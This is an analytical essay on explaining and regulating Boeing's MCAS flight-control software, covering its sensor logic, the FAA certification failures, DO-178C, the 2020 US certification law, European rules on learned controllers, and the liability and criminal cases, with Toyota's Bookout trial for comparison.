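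Suppose MCAS is only a handling aid. If it misses a high angle of attack, the column feels too light for a while, but a false alarm pushes the nose of a healthy aircraft towards the ground. The designer should then require both sensors to agree, or shut MCAS down when they differ. If MCAS is instead the aircraft's main defence against a stall, missing a high angle could kill everyone on board, which is a reason to act when either sensor shows one. Nobody can explain why one of these rules is right without first stating what the system is for. Bergstra and Burgess say that using both sensors to avoid a single point of failure has no clear meaning until somebody decides which failure to prevent.

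The original single-vane rule falls between the two-sensor voting rules on both kinds of error. Bergstra and Burgess guessed that Boeing's engineers might have chosen it as a compromise, perhaps because requiring the sensors to agree would have disabled MCAS too often, but had no evidence for this.

The calculation leaves out how often the angle is really dangerous, and this can matter a great deal. Let *p* be the fraction of the time that it is dangerous, and let *c* be how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Changing from "either" to "both" lowers the false-alarm probability by 0.003992 and raises the missed-danger probability by 0.015872. "Both" is therefore the better rule when

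0.003992 × (1 − *p*) > 0.015872 × *p* × *c*

If the angle is dangerous one time in a thousand, acting on either sensor alone makes sense only if a missed danger is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm (*c* > 250).

This may help explain why some real anti-stall systems follow the opposite of the rule that Bergstra and Burgess consider natural. A stick pusher shoves the control column forward when an aircraft is about to stall. According to the reference article *Stall Protection Systems (SPS)*, stick pushers normally activate only if two computers agree, because designers would rather have no push than an unwanted one. Since a system's anti-stall purpose does not determine its sensor rule, an explanation of the rule also needs to cover how harmful each error would be and how often the danger arises.

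It should also cover the assumption that the vanes fail independently. Ice, or the same repair mistake made twice, could disable both vanes together. If that happened one time in a thousand, the false-alarm probability for the "both" rule would be at least 0.001 × 0.2² = 0.00004, ten times the figure in the table.

Boeing's new rule is closest to the one in the last row, but it allows a difference of up to 5.5 degrees and has an exception. MCAS shuts down only when two apparently valid readings conflict, as they would after a bird strike or a bad calibration. If the electronics detect that one vane's circuit has failed, MCAS continues with the other vane alone, according to the FAA. If that vane also failed on the same flight, which the FAA considers extremely improbable, MCAS could make only one push.

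A third sensor would make shutdowns much rarer. In the simplified calculation, a three-sensor system that shuts down only when no two sensors agree has a shutdown probability of *f*²(3 − 2*f*) = 0.000298, compared with 0.0199 for two sensors. This supports Bergstra and Burgess's wish for a third vane.

### What changes with a learned controller

Bergstra and Burgess also imagined using machine learning to monitor both vanes and detect when a sudden change in one of them was a fault. Engineers would choose examples and a training method for such a program instead of writing a rule for when to distrust a vane. Training would produce a large set of numbers that determined the program's behaviour, so someone could read all of its code and still not know when it would ignore a vane.

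Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, lists what needs explaining in a case like this, including individual decisions and the overall logic of the trained model. These correspond roughly to the single decision and the algorithm in ordinary software. Engineers can describe a model's logic with a simpler approximation, though the approximation may not represent the model accurately. Ward also asks whether the model's internal numbers and structures match concepts that people understand. This is usually less of a problem in handwritten code, since a programmer can name a variable "left vane reading".

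The list also includes the learning algorithm, the procedure that produces the model. Engineers know that training some simple kinds of model will reach a solution in a reasonable time, but Ward notes that they may not know whether training a neural network will reach one at all.

The choice of training examples also needs an explanation. Suppose engineers train a program to choose between the sensor rules "both" and "either", and count the two kinds of error as equally bad. If half of the training examples involve dangerous angles, the program will learn to prefer "either", which is wrong in about 0.2 percent of the examples, compared with 0.8 percent for "both". But if the angle is dangerous only one time in a thousand in real flight, "either" will make about 200 times as many errors as "both". The finished program would contain no sign of this mistake, so to find it an outsider would need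 to know what proportion of the examples involved dangerous angles and why the engineers chose it.

Ward's remaining item is the logic of the whole system, since a learned model is often only one part of it. Engineers could put a fixed limit on what a learned component can do, like the redesigned MCAS's limit on stabiliser movement. If MCAS had a learned component, they could then explain the most that MCAS could do to the aircraft, even if they could not fully explain why the component used one vane's reading rather than the other's.

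A controller that keeps learning in service is harder to explain. Bergstra and Burgess suggest that a future MCAS might adapt to a particular pilot's habits. Citing a book chapter on testing autonomous systems, they add that such a version must not be safety-critical for the foreseeable future. A description of its behaviour that was accurate on the day of approval could be wrong a few months later, and two aircraft delivered with identical software might need different explanations.

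## What a regulator needs to have explained

A certification official has to judge a system before it has had an accident, and mostly from documents that the manufacturer wrote. For software that can move an aircraft's controls by itself, the official needs to understand:

- what the system is for
- how far, how fast and how often it can move the controls, which engineers call its authority
- how it can fail, and how severe each failure would be
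- what its designers assume people will do when it fails
- every later change to any of these.

Boeing gave the FAA some information about MCAS on most of these points, but the agency's engineers did not fully understand the system until after the first crash. Three inquiries reconstructed how this happened, and they largely agree on the facts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review worked from the certification records. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, drew on about 600,000 pages of documents and is much harsher in tone. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline and made no recommendations.

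The FAA authorises some of Boeing's own employees to approve work on its behalf. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, about 1,500 people worked in the part of Boeing that did this work, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45, including 24 engineers. According to the watchdog's figures in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX by late 2013. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017, when it approved the aircraft, all 91. An explanation of MCAS therefore had to reach both the FAA and the Boeing employees who acted for it.

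### What Boeing said MCAS was for

Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA early on, in two lines of text in 482 slides at a May 2012 meeting to familiarise officials with the aircraft, according to the watchdog's timeline reported by Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented MCAS as a minor modification to an existing system, and as something that would work only at higher speeds. MCAS did not get a detailed review because Boeing also indicated that it would not activate often, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

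In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call a new function, MCAS. According to the minutes, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, emphasising its newness might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim software. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA accepted the plan.

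Boeing denies hiding anything. In a letter to the committee, it said its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and expressly called it new. The committee accepted that some documents did so, and that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system. Describing it as part of that system was therefore accurate, but gave an official little reason to look more closely.

Many of Boeing's engineers may also have believed it. They told the Joint Authorities Technical Review that they did not see MCAS as new, partly because the company's military tanker already had a system of that name. But the tanker's version moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power. It took readings from at least two sensors, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the column. An official who heard that the airliner had the tanker's system would have misunderstood it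 on all four points.

Calling a feature new can lead the FAA to open an issue paper, a document in which it and the manufacturer settle how an unusual feature will meet the rules. Boeing and the FAA produced 88 of these for the 737 MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought officials would probably have required one if they had fully understood the function. MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the column felt, which the regulations had never anticipated. The panel believed that an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pilots move with the column. The panel made this judgement after two crashes, but it is plausible, since anyone analysing a new use of the stabiliser would want to know whether a pilot could resist it.

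### The change in March 2016

MCAS as first designed could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much.

Boeing analysed the failures of MCAS using revision C of its requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed values therefore needed no new assessment.

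Information can evidently reach a regulator without reaching the person there who needs it. Some people at the FAA knew about the change. Boeing told the House committee that it had shared the expanded operating range "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff saw the new version working during flight tests. The watchdog's timeline supports part of this. The agency's test pilots knew, but the engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment said he did not, and he recommended letting Boeing approve the assessment itself. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents covering the increase.

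Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign of MCAS on the morning of March 30, 2016. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official agreed, thinking that MCAS still worked as originally designed. The exchange later figured in the criminal case against Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the pilot had heard about the redesign when he wrote to the official.

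### How severe a failure would be

Certification rules tie the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. A hazardous failure, which might kill a few people or badly overload the crew, should have a probability of no more than about one in ten million per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, the limit is about one in a billion.

Boeing rated one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review objected to how it met the limit. The safety assessment gave a probability of one in a thousand that the aircraft would be flying in the unusual conditions where this failure was hazardous. It multiplied this by the probability *q* that the system would fail:

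0.001 × *q* ≤ 0.0000001, so *q* ≤ 0.0001

A system that failed once in 10,000 hours could pass. The panel said this approach was not standard, because the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from guidance on choosing flight tests. Multiplying by that figure also assumes that the failure is less serious in ordinary flight. If it is equally dangerous there, *q* itself has to be below one in ten million, a thousand times stricter. Both accident flights were climbing normally after takeoff when a false reading triggered MCAS.

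Boeing made a different mistake with the angle-of-attack vanes. Its analysis of combined failures considered only the worst case, in which one vane stops working and the other gives a wrong reading. Boeing had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS used one vane at a time, so it made the failure of a single vane dangerous, and that is much more common. Suppose each vane fails once in 100,000 flight hours, independently of the other. Both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which is rare enough to be acceptable even for a catastrophic event. The vane that MCAS is using will fail 100,000 times as often.

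The FAA had no chance to notice because Boeing treated this analysis as an internal document. The certification rules did not draw attention to the vanes either. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the Changed Product Rule limits the review to the changes and the areas they affect. The vanes affected MCAS but were unchanged from the 737 NG and unaffected by MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the review, which would have covered the vanes.

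The FAA (2021) later summarised its review of the aircraft and listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its conclusions.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The severity of an MCAS failure depended on how quickly a pilot would react, and Boeing assumed four seconds. The figure comes from FAA guidance for test flights. When test pilots try out a malfunction, they often allow one second to recognise it and wait three more before correcting it, to imitate a pilot who was not expecting it. Manufacturers seem to have treated this delay as a prediction that airline pilots will respond correctly within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

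The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. It cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. The guidance required a manufacturer to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second, so manufacturers could use the four-second default without justifying it.

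Boeing had its own evidence that the assumption was risky. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. From 2015 Boeing recorded this in an internal document, which it updated six times, but it did not tell the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

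One slow pilot in a simulator does not show how airline crews in general would behave, but an official would want to see such a result because it shows how much depends on the four seconds. A pilot who takes ten seconds to respond faces the whole nine-second movement that MCAS can make at low speed.

Boeing also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it expected the crew to retrim the aircraft after each. In June 2016 an engineer asked whether a test pilot's difficulty with repeated activations was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could over time end up badly out of trim, as happened in the Lion Air accident more than two years later.

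An official could not have questioned these assumptions without seeing them. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, while the details and important assumptions stayed in internal papers called coordination sheets. Tests of pilots' reactions can also be unreliable. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during the recertification of the 737 MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

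### An explanation scattered over many documents

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA staff could not have learned the architecture of MCAS, its inputs or the limits of its authority from the documents they received. Much of what the FAA needed was in its own files or Boeing's, but many of the certification documents were revisions of older ones for the 737 NG, and each described only the part of MCAS that concerned it. The documents most closely related to MCAS fell under two separate certification plans, one for the stabiliser and one for the automatic flight controls. Different groups had also heard different things in briefings.

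The FAA reached a similar conclusion when it reviewed the original certification after the Lion Air crash. According to a draft that the House committee quotes from the watchdog's timeline, an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system or its links to other systems from the safety assessment alone. The review began in January 2019, nearly two years after the agency had approved the aircraft. Several FAA engineers said it was the first time anyone had shown them a full picture of how MCAS worked.

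The assessments also came late. Boeing submitted the stabiliser analysis in November 2016, and the FAA accepted it the next month and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected the analysis of the automatic flight controls because it contained information that needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

People inside Boeing were confused too. In December 2015 an employee who acted for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS or whether the software did some checking. Six months later an adviser to the employees in this role asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.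 If the engineer in charge did not know this, the FAA was unlikely to work it out from fragments of information.

The panel's recommendations come close to requiring manufacturers to describe their systems intelligibly. The panel wanted the FAA to reject any description of a function if the manufacturer had split it among several documents, and to require a full list of changes, however trivial, with a description of each system and its connections. This would make it much harder for a manufacturer to disclose every detail of a system without explaining how it works.

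But officials can understand a hazard and still approve the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cables, which fragments from a broken engine could cut. An expert panel found that the proposed way of meeting the rule fell below the minimum level of safety. Management overruled at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical specialists, who opposed accepting it. A better explanation from Boeing would not have changed this, although the accountability half of explicability would at least require the responsible manager to give reasons.

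### What DO-178C makes traceable

DO-178C, the standard for airliner software, already requires a lot of explanation. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published it in 2011, and the FAA accepts it as a way to show that software meets the certification rules. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D, for minor failures, has 26. The safety assessment determines the level, so a manufacturer that underestimates a failure's severity will do less checking.

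The standard requires links in both directions along a chain:

1. System requirements state what the software must do for the aircraft.
2. High-level software requirements restate this in terms of inputs and outputs.
3. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code.
4. The source code carries out the low-level requirements.
5. Tests, with their recorded results, check the code against both sets of software requirements.

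Level D omits some of the lower links. At the stricter levels, an auditor can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, or a requirement to its code and tests. Engineers also measure which code the tests run, which helps them find unexplained code. If some code never runs in a test based on a requirement, they have to explain why it is there, add the missing requirement or test, or remove the code.

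It is much less useful for finding a bad requirement. Suppose the software is required to tilt the stabiliser whenever the selected vane reads above a threshold. A tester feeds in a high reading, sees the correct command and records a pass. The requirement covers only the reading, so the test passes whether or not the aircraft's nose is actually high. Every link in the chain is sound, but the software will still push an otherwise working aircraft towards the ground when a broken vane reads high.

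DO-178C provides a partial remedy by requiring the software team to send derived requirements, which do not follow from any higher-level requirement, to the people assessing the aircraft's safety. If programmers had come up with the five-second wait before MCAS could act again, for instance, they would have had to submit it for this assessment. But an assessor who believed that pilots would fully retrim the aircraft each time would probably have approved it.

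The aircraft's system requirements come from a separate process, for which Boeing chose to follow the guideline ARP4754A. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had applied it only to the changed areas of the aircraft. Some requirements were not traceable, and Boeing kept its assumptions separate from its requirements, with no obvious way to check that the assumptions stayed valid as the design changed. Someone could have traced the MCAS code back to a requirement without finding a link to the assumption about pilots on which that requirement depended. That missing link matters more to a regulator than most of the links between the requirement and the code.

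### The 2020 US law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Section 105 lists safety-critical information that the manufacturer of an airliner must give to the FAA itself, even if the agency has delegated the approval.

| What the manufacturer must disclose | What this would have covered for MCAS |
|---|---|
| The design, operation, intended functions and failure modes of any system that works a safety-critical flight control, or changes the flight path or airspeed, without a pilot's command | The single vane, the repeated commands and the limit on stabiliser movement |
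| The same details for autopilots and automatic throttles, and how they show the crew what mode they are in | Very little, since MCAS worked only with the autopilot off |
| Any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects, or has concluded, would be hazardous or catastrophic | The simulator result for a pilot who took more than ten seconds |
| Any handling quality that meets the rules only with the help of software | The control column that felt too light |
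| A safety assessment of these systems, and of any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | The analysis of MCAS together with the vanes |
| New information, or a change in design or analysis, that would materially alter an earlier submission | The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees |

The FAA must also set several points during certification for checking whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Flight manuals must describe any system that acts without a pilot's command. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA must revoke the airline pilot's certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about the listed matters on the manufacturer's behalf.

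The table closely follows the failures of the MCAS approval. Its main weakness is that some items depend on the manufacturer's judgement. A company that sincerely believes pilots will react in four seconds may never conclude that a failure is hazardous, in which case the third item does not apply. The first item is stronger because it covers every system that moves the controls without a pilot's command, however harmless the manufacturer thinks it is.

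Section 105 also requires manufacturers to submit information, but it does not require that an official be able to understand it. Boeing could have met this requirement with every detail of MCAS spread across forty documents. But the law lets the FAA decide the form and timing of submissions, so the agency could require one complete description of each system, as the international panel recommended.

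In October 2022, Reuters reported a letter in which the FAA told Boeing that its safety documents for the 737 MAX 7, a smaller version of the aircraft, were incomplete. The documents lacked, among other things, information about the human responses that Boeing assumed in catastrophic situations, the same kind of information that had been missing for MCAS. The agency set out in January 2023 what it expected manufacturers to submit, and in August 2024 it updated its general rule on system safety assessments, which the panel had urged it to do quickly.

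Other reforms have taken longer. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the inspector general thought much work remained. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process for the 737 MAX, and that this process had contributed to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The OIG made 14 recommendations and lists two as still open. One open recommendation is to update the Changed Product Rule, which left the vanes out of the review.

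### Learned controllers under European rules

An official can read the requirements for MCAS and work out what it will do, but the requirements for a learned controller may state only how often it must be right. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has tried to specify what manufacturers should explain instead. The second edition of its machine learning guidance, from March 2024, defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, at a suitable time and level of detail.

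EASA divides explainability into two kinds. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification officials and accident investigators. Operational explainability is for pilots and others who use the system while it is working. EASA separates the two because a pilot has far less time than an investigator to take in an explanation.

For the first group, a manufacturer should identify who needs explanations and what each of them needs explained, and document the methods for explaining it. The system should also record enough data for people to reconstruct its behaviour afterwards. Suppose a learned program decides which angle-of-attack vane to trust. A certification official might need to know which flight conditions the training data covered and which inputs most influence the choice. An investigator would need the readings from both vanes and the program's output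 at each moment. The pilot might need only a message that the program has stopped trusting the left vane.

This is better than a general demand for transparency because an official can check whether the manufacturer has named an audience and met that audience's stated need. However, the manufacturer still proposes what that need is. Because explanations of a learned model may be only approximate, EASA also relies on evidence about the data, the training process and the system's performance in tests.

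The 2024 document is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA took comments on it until February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general provisions to particular fields of aviation.

The EU's AI Act, a general law from 2024, sets more detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must write technical documentation that covers the system's purpose, its general logic, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, the training data, the tests, and changes over the system's lifetime. This comes close to the list at the start of this section, and it gives the regulator access to the assumptions. The systems must also log events automatically. Makers must give the organisations that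 use them instructions that state the systems' capabilities, their limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which they could become dangerous.

These duties apply to aviation only indirectly. AI in aircraft remains under existing aviation law, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. Cars and trains are treated similarly. Medical devices are not, so if an infusion pump used a learned controller as a safety component and needed an outside body's approval, the duties would apply to its maker directly. The original MCAS would probably have fallen outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

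The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Under the original text, the high-risk requirements apply to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year. On either timetable, the maker of that infusion pump does not yet have to give a regulator this documentation in December 2026.

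## What courts and accident investigators need to have explained

A court examines one flight or drive that has already ended badly, while a regulator has to judge whether a design will be safe on every future one. The court needs to know what the system did on that occasion, whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, and who is responsible for the result. A judge hearing a claim over the Lion Air crash, for example, would need to know that the left angle-of-attack vane read about 21 degrees too high, although an official can approve an aircraft without knowing which vane will break.

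Courts also get information differently from regulators. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, distinguish between information that people running a system must provide from the start ("push") and information that someone challenging the system has to seek out ("pull"). Certification relies mostly on push, because the manufacturer submits documents whether or not anyone has complained. A lawsuit relies on pull, so a lawyer who doesn't know a log exists may not ask for it.

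A jury can find a design defective even if a regulator has approved it. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive*, a divided US appeals court ruled that FAA certification does not block claims under state product liability law. According to *Clear of Conflict*, a law review comment, the court thought such claims complement aviation safety rather than frustrate it.

Accident investigators try to find out what happened to prevent similar accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for air accident investigations, their purpose is not to assign blame or liability. US law also bars the use of the NTSB's probable cause reports in lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can use factual material that its staff gather. A family suing a manufacturer may therefore need its own experts to explain the crash, even after the NTSB has published its findings.

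### Offering a safer design

Under the most common American test for a defective design, courts weigh a product's foreseeable risks against the alternative designs. The law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *Reflections on Boeing's Exposure Following the 737 MAX Crashes*, expected this test to suit MCAS because Boeing could perhaps have added more safeguards. Courts in some states instead ask whether the product failed to meet an ordinary consumer's expectations. But Twerski (2020) contends in *An Essay on the Quieting of Products Liability Law* that, in practice, plaintiffs in those states also offer an alternative design.

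The law professor W. Bradley Wendel studied the Boeing lawsuits in *Technological Solutions to Human Error and How They Can Kill You* (2019). According to Bergstra and Burgess, he advises lawyers who allege a design problem to present a "rational alternative design" that would have avoided it, which implies that the manufacturer should have avoided it too. Lawyers more often call this a "reasonable alternative design".

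Bergstra and Burgess argue that outsiders cannot credibly design flight software. Its parts depend on one another in so many ways that nobody should trust a proposal without testing it, and the manufacturer's lawyers could easily make the proposal look naive. Inventing a version of MCAS that would have avoided both crashes is also too easy. Deleting MCAS would have avoided them, but the aircraft would then have failed the handling rules that MCAS was there to meet, so a serious alternative has to meet those rules as well as remove the danger.

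They make an exception for Boeing's own redesign, because Boeing's engineers knew the whole aircraft, but still think it would be unreasonable to hold the redesign's existence against the company, since outsiders cannot tell how hard it was to devise and check. American courts restrict this evidence for a different reason, which is to avoid discouraging manufacturers from making improvements. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars lawyers from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but they can still use it for some other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the manufacturer disputes this.

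The objection is strong against a computer scientist working from news reports, but weaker against an expert with time to run tests and a court order to inspect the manufacturer's files. Lawyers also may not need to invent an alternative design, because they could point to the more cautious MCAS on Boeing's military tanker. An expert would still have to show that this version could meet the airliner's handling requirements, but nobody could fairly accuse the expert of designing it with hindsight.

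### Four faults in how Boeing made the software

Bergstra and Burgess suggest looking for software process flaws rather than for a new design. They focus on cases where engineers departed from their company's own process and accepted the software on insufficient grounds. A lawyer could investigate such a departure by comparing the company's rules with its records. Bergstra and Burgess propose four candidate flaws, each of which requires different evidence.

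The safety classification of MCAS may have been wrong. Boeing reportedly gave it level B under DO-178C, the level for software whose failure would be hazardous. Bergstra and Burgess argue that this makes little sense if MCAS was only a handling aid, since a failure to act would only leave the control column too light. The hazard must therefore have come from MCAS acting when it should not. In that case, they say, MCAS was more dangerous than the problem it was meant to correct, and level C or below was the only reasonable classification for a properly functioning MCAS.

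The last step of the argument does not follow, because a system can be worth having even if one of its failures is worse than the problem it solves, provided that failure is rare enough. An airbag that inflates on an open road could kill the driver, but carmakers still fit airbags because this rarely happens and crashes are common. A lawyer would still do well to ask what failure Boeing's engineers had in mind when they chose level B.

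Boeing may have neglected its earlier experience from the tanker project. The relevant evidence would be any record of why the airliner's version of the system dropped the tanker's safeguards. A court could judge Boeing's reasons if the record showed that it considered and rejected each safeguard, but evidence that nobody considered them would support the suspicion of neglect.

The requirement to make one aircraft feel like another may have been too unfamiliar. A court would want to see how Boeing turned this goal into something that test pilots could measure.

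**The intervention may have been too strong.** A court would look for the research used to decide how far and for how long the system moved the stabiliser. Of the candidate explanations, this one has the best support from the official inquiries, because the international panel found no documented safety analysis of the higher limit.

Finding a flaw would not necessarily prove that anyone was negligent. The law professor Bryan Choi argues that courts should judge people who write safety-critical software as they judge doctors, by the standards of their profession. Bergstra and Burgess discuss his argument and apply it to their own method. If most software projects contain process flaws, and no known method reliably prevents them, it may be unrealistic to expect competent engineers to have avoided them. A lawyer would then have to show that this flaw was worse than those found in ordinary practice.

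### Putting odds on a flaw

The best evidence of a process flaw would be testimony from the engineers, who may not cooperate. For this situation, Bergstra and Burgess suggest a method based on Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The court begins with its own odds that a particular flaw occurred. A witness confirms some piece of evidence *E*. An expert on software processes, who need not know anything about Boeing in particular, then tells the court how much more likely *E* is if the flaw is present than if it is absent. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the court multiplies its odds by it:

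new odds = old odds × P(*E* if the flaw occurred) / P(*E* if it did not)

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Boeing misclassified MCAS, which means odds of 1 to 4, and then learns that the safety file contains no analysis dated after the final change to the requirements. An expert estimates that half of misclassified projects have such a gap, compared with 5 percent of correctly classified ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so the new odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, or 2.5 to 1. That is a probability of 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71 percent.

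Counting projects gives the same answer. Of 100 similar projects, 20 are misclassified and 10 of those have the gap. Of the other 80, 4 have it, so 10 of the 14 projects with the gap are misclassified.

In most civil cases the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so a probability of 71 percent would establish that the flaw occurred. But a judge who started with odds of 1 to 20 would end with odds of 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Both judges would have used the expert's number correctly but reached opposite conclusions. If a criminal court required 95 percent, the first judge would need a likelihood ratio of 76.

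The plaintiff must also show that the flaw caused the crash. If there is a 60 percent chance that a misclassification would have led to this accident, the probability that one occurred and caused it is 0.71 × 0.6, or about 43 percent. Further evidence can help, but the court cannot multiply the odds by 10 again if the second item follows from the first. For example, a missing signature on a safety analysis adds almost no evidence once the court knows the analysis itself is missing.

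The hardest part would be finding the likelihood ratio. Bergstra and Burgess point to DNA cases, where courts have growing experience with this kind of reasoning. DNA experts can estimate how often a genetic profile occurs because they have large databases. Nobody seems to have a comparable database of software projects that records which ones were misclassified and what their files looked like. Without one, the ratio of 10 in the example would be an expert's guess.

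Under the proposal, the likelihood ratio goes into the official record, but the court does not disclose its starting odds, final odds or threshold. This could make a judgment hard to appeal, because the losing side would not know whether the expert's evidence or the judge's initial opinion had decided the case.

Bergstra and Burgess call their four candidates speculation. They also concede that some of the public information they used may be false, and that they lack the expertise in software measurement to supply likelihood ratios themselves. They hope, more modestly, that a shared list of possible flaws would help airlines, suppliers, regulators and Boeing divide responsibility without investigating every detail.

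### Toyota's source code

*Bookout v. Toyota*, which an Oklahoma jury decided in October 2013, shows what outside experts can do with access to the code. In 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. It left a long skid mark and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

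NASA engineers had studied Toyota's electronic throttles for the US government and found no electronic cause for such incidents. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had more time with the source code. He and his colleagues read it over many months in a secure room under strict confidentiality terms.

Barr testified that one software task both controlled the throttle and ran several of the safeguards meant to catch a throttle fault. If a corrupted bit of memory stopped this task, the throttle could stay open and those safeguards would stop working. In tests on a car, a driver already braking might have had to release the pedal completely before a remaining safeguard would act. Barr also testified that NASA had believed the car's main memory could detect such corruption, which was not true of the 2005 Camry. Philip Koopman, a specialist in software safety, testified that Toyota's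 design fell short of accepted practice.

The experts could not show that this fault had occurred in Bookout's car. Restarting the computer would have cleared its memory, so the jury had to infer the cause from evidence that the fault was possible, the skid marks and the driver's account. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, and the company settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

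The jury did not have to read code or know programming to understand that one task could fail and disable its own safeguards. But specialists needed many months to find that explanation, and most injured people could not pay for the work. Toyota treated the task's real name as confidential, so people in the courtroom called it "Task X", and the real name does not appear in the public record.

### The criminal case over MCAS

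In a criminal case, prosecutors need to establish what particular people knew and intended. The US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

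Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's former chief technical pilot. They relied partly on a message he sent a colleague in November 2016, after noticing in a simulator that MCAS worked at low speeds. In it, he said he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him of all four remaining charges after deliberating for less than two hours.

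The verdict is consistent with the inquiries' findings about MCAS. The jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt that one man committed fraud, and a company can fail to explain its software to a regulator without any employee intending to deceive. Other employees may have known more than he did. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) reports that internal messages Boeing gave to investigators showed that its engineers and test pilots had known about the MCAS problem well before the crashes.

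The case against the company went on much longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. The government then agreed not to prosecute under a new deal worth about $1.1 billion, and O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that he disagreed with the government about the public interest but lacked the authority to refuse. Some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

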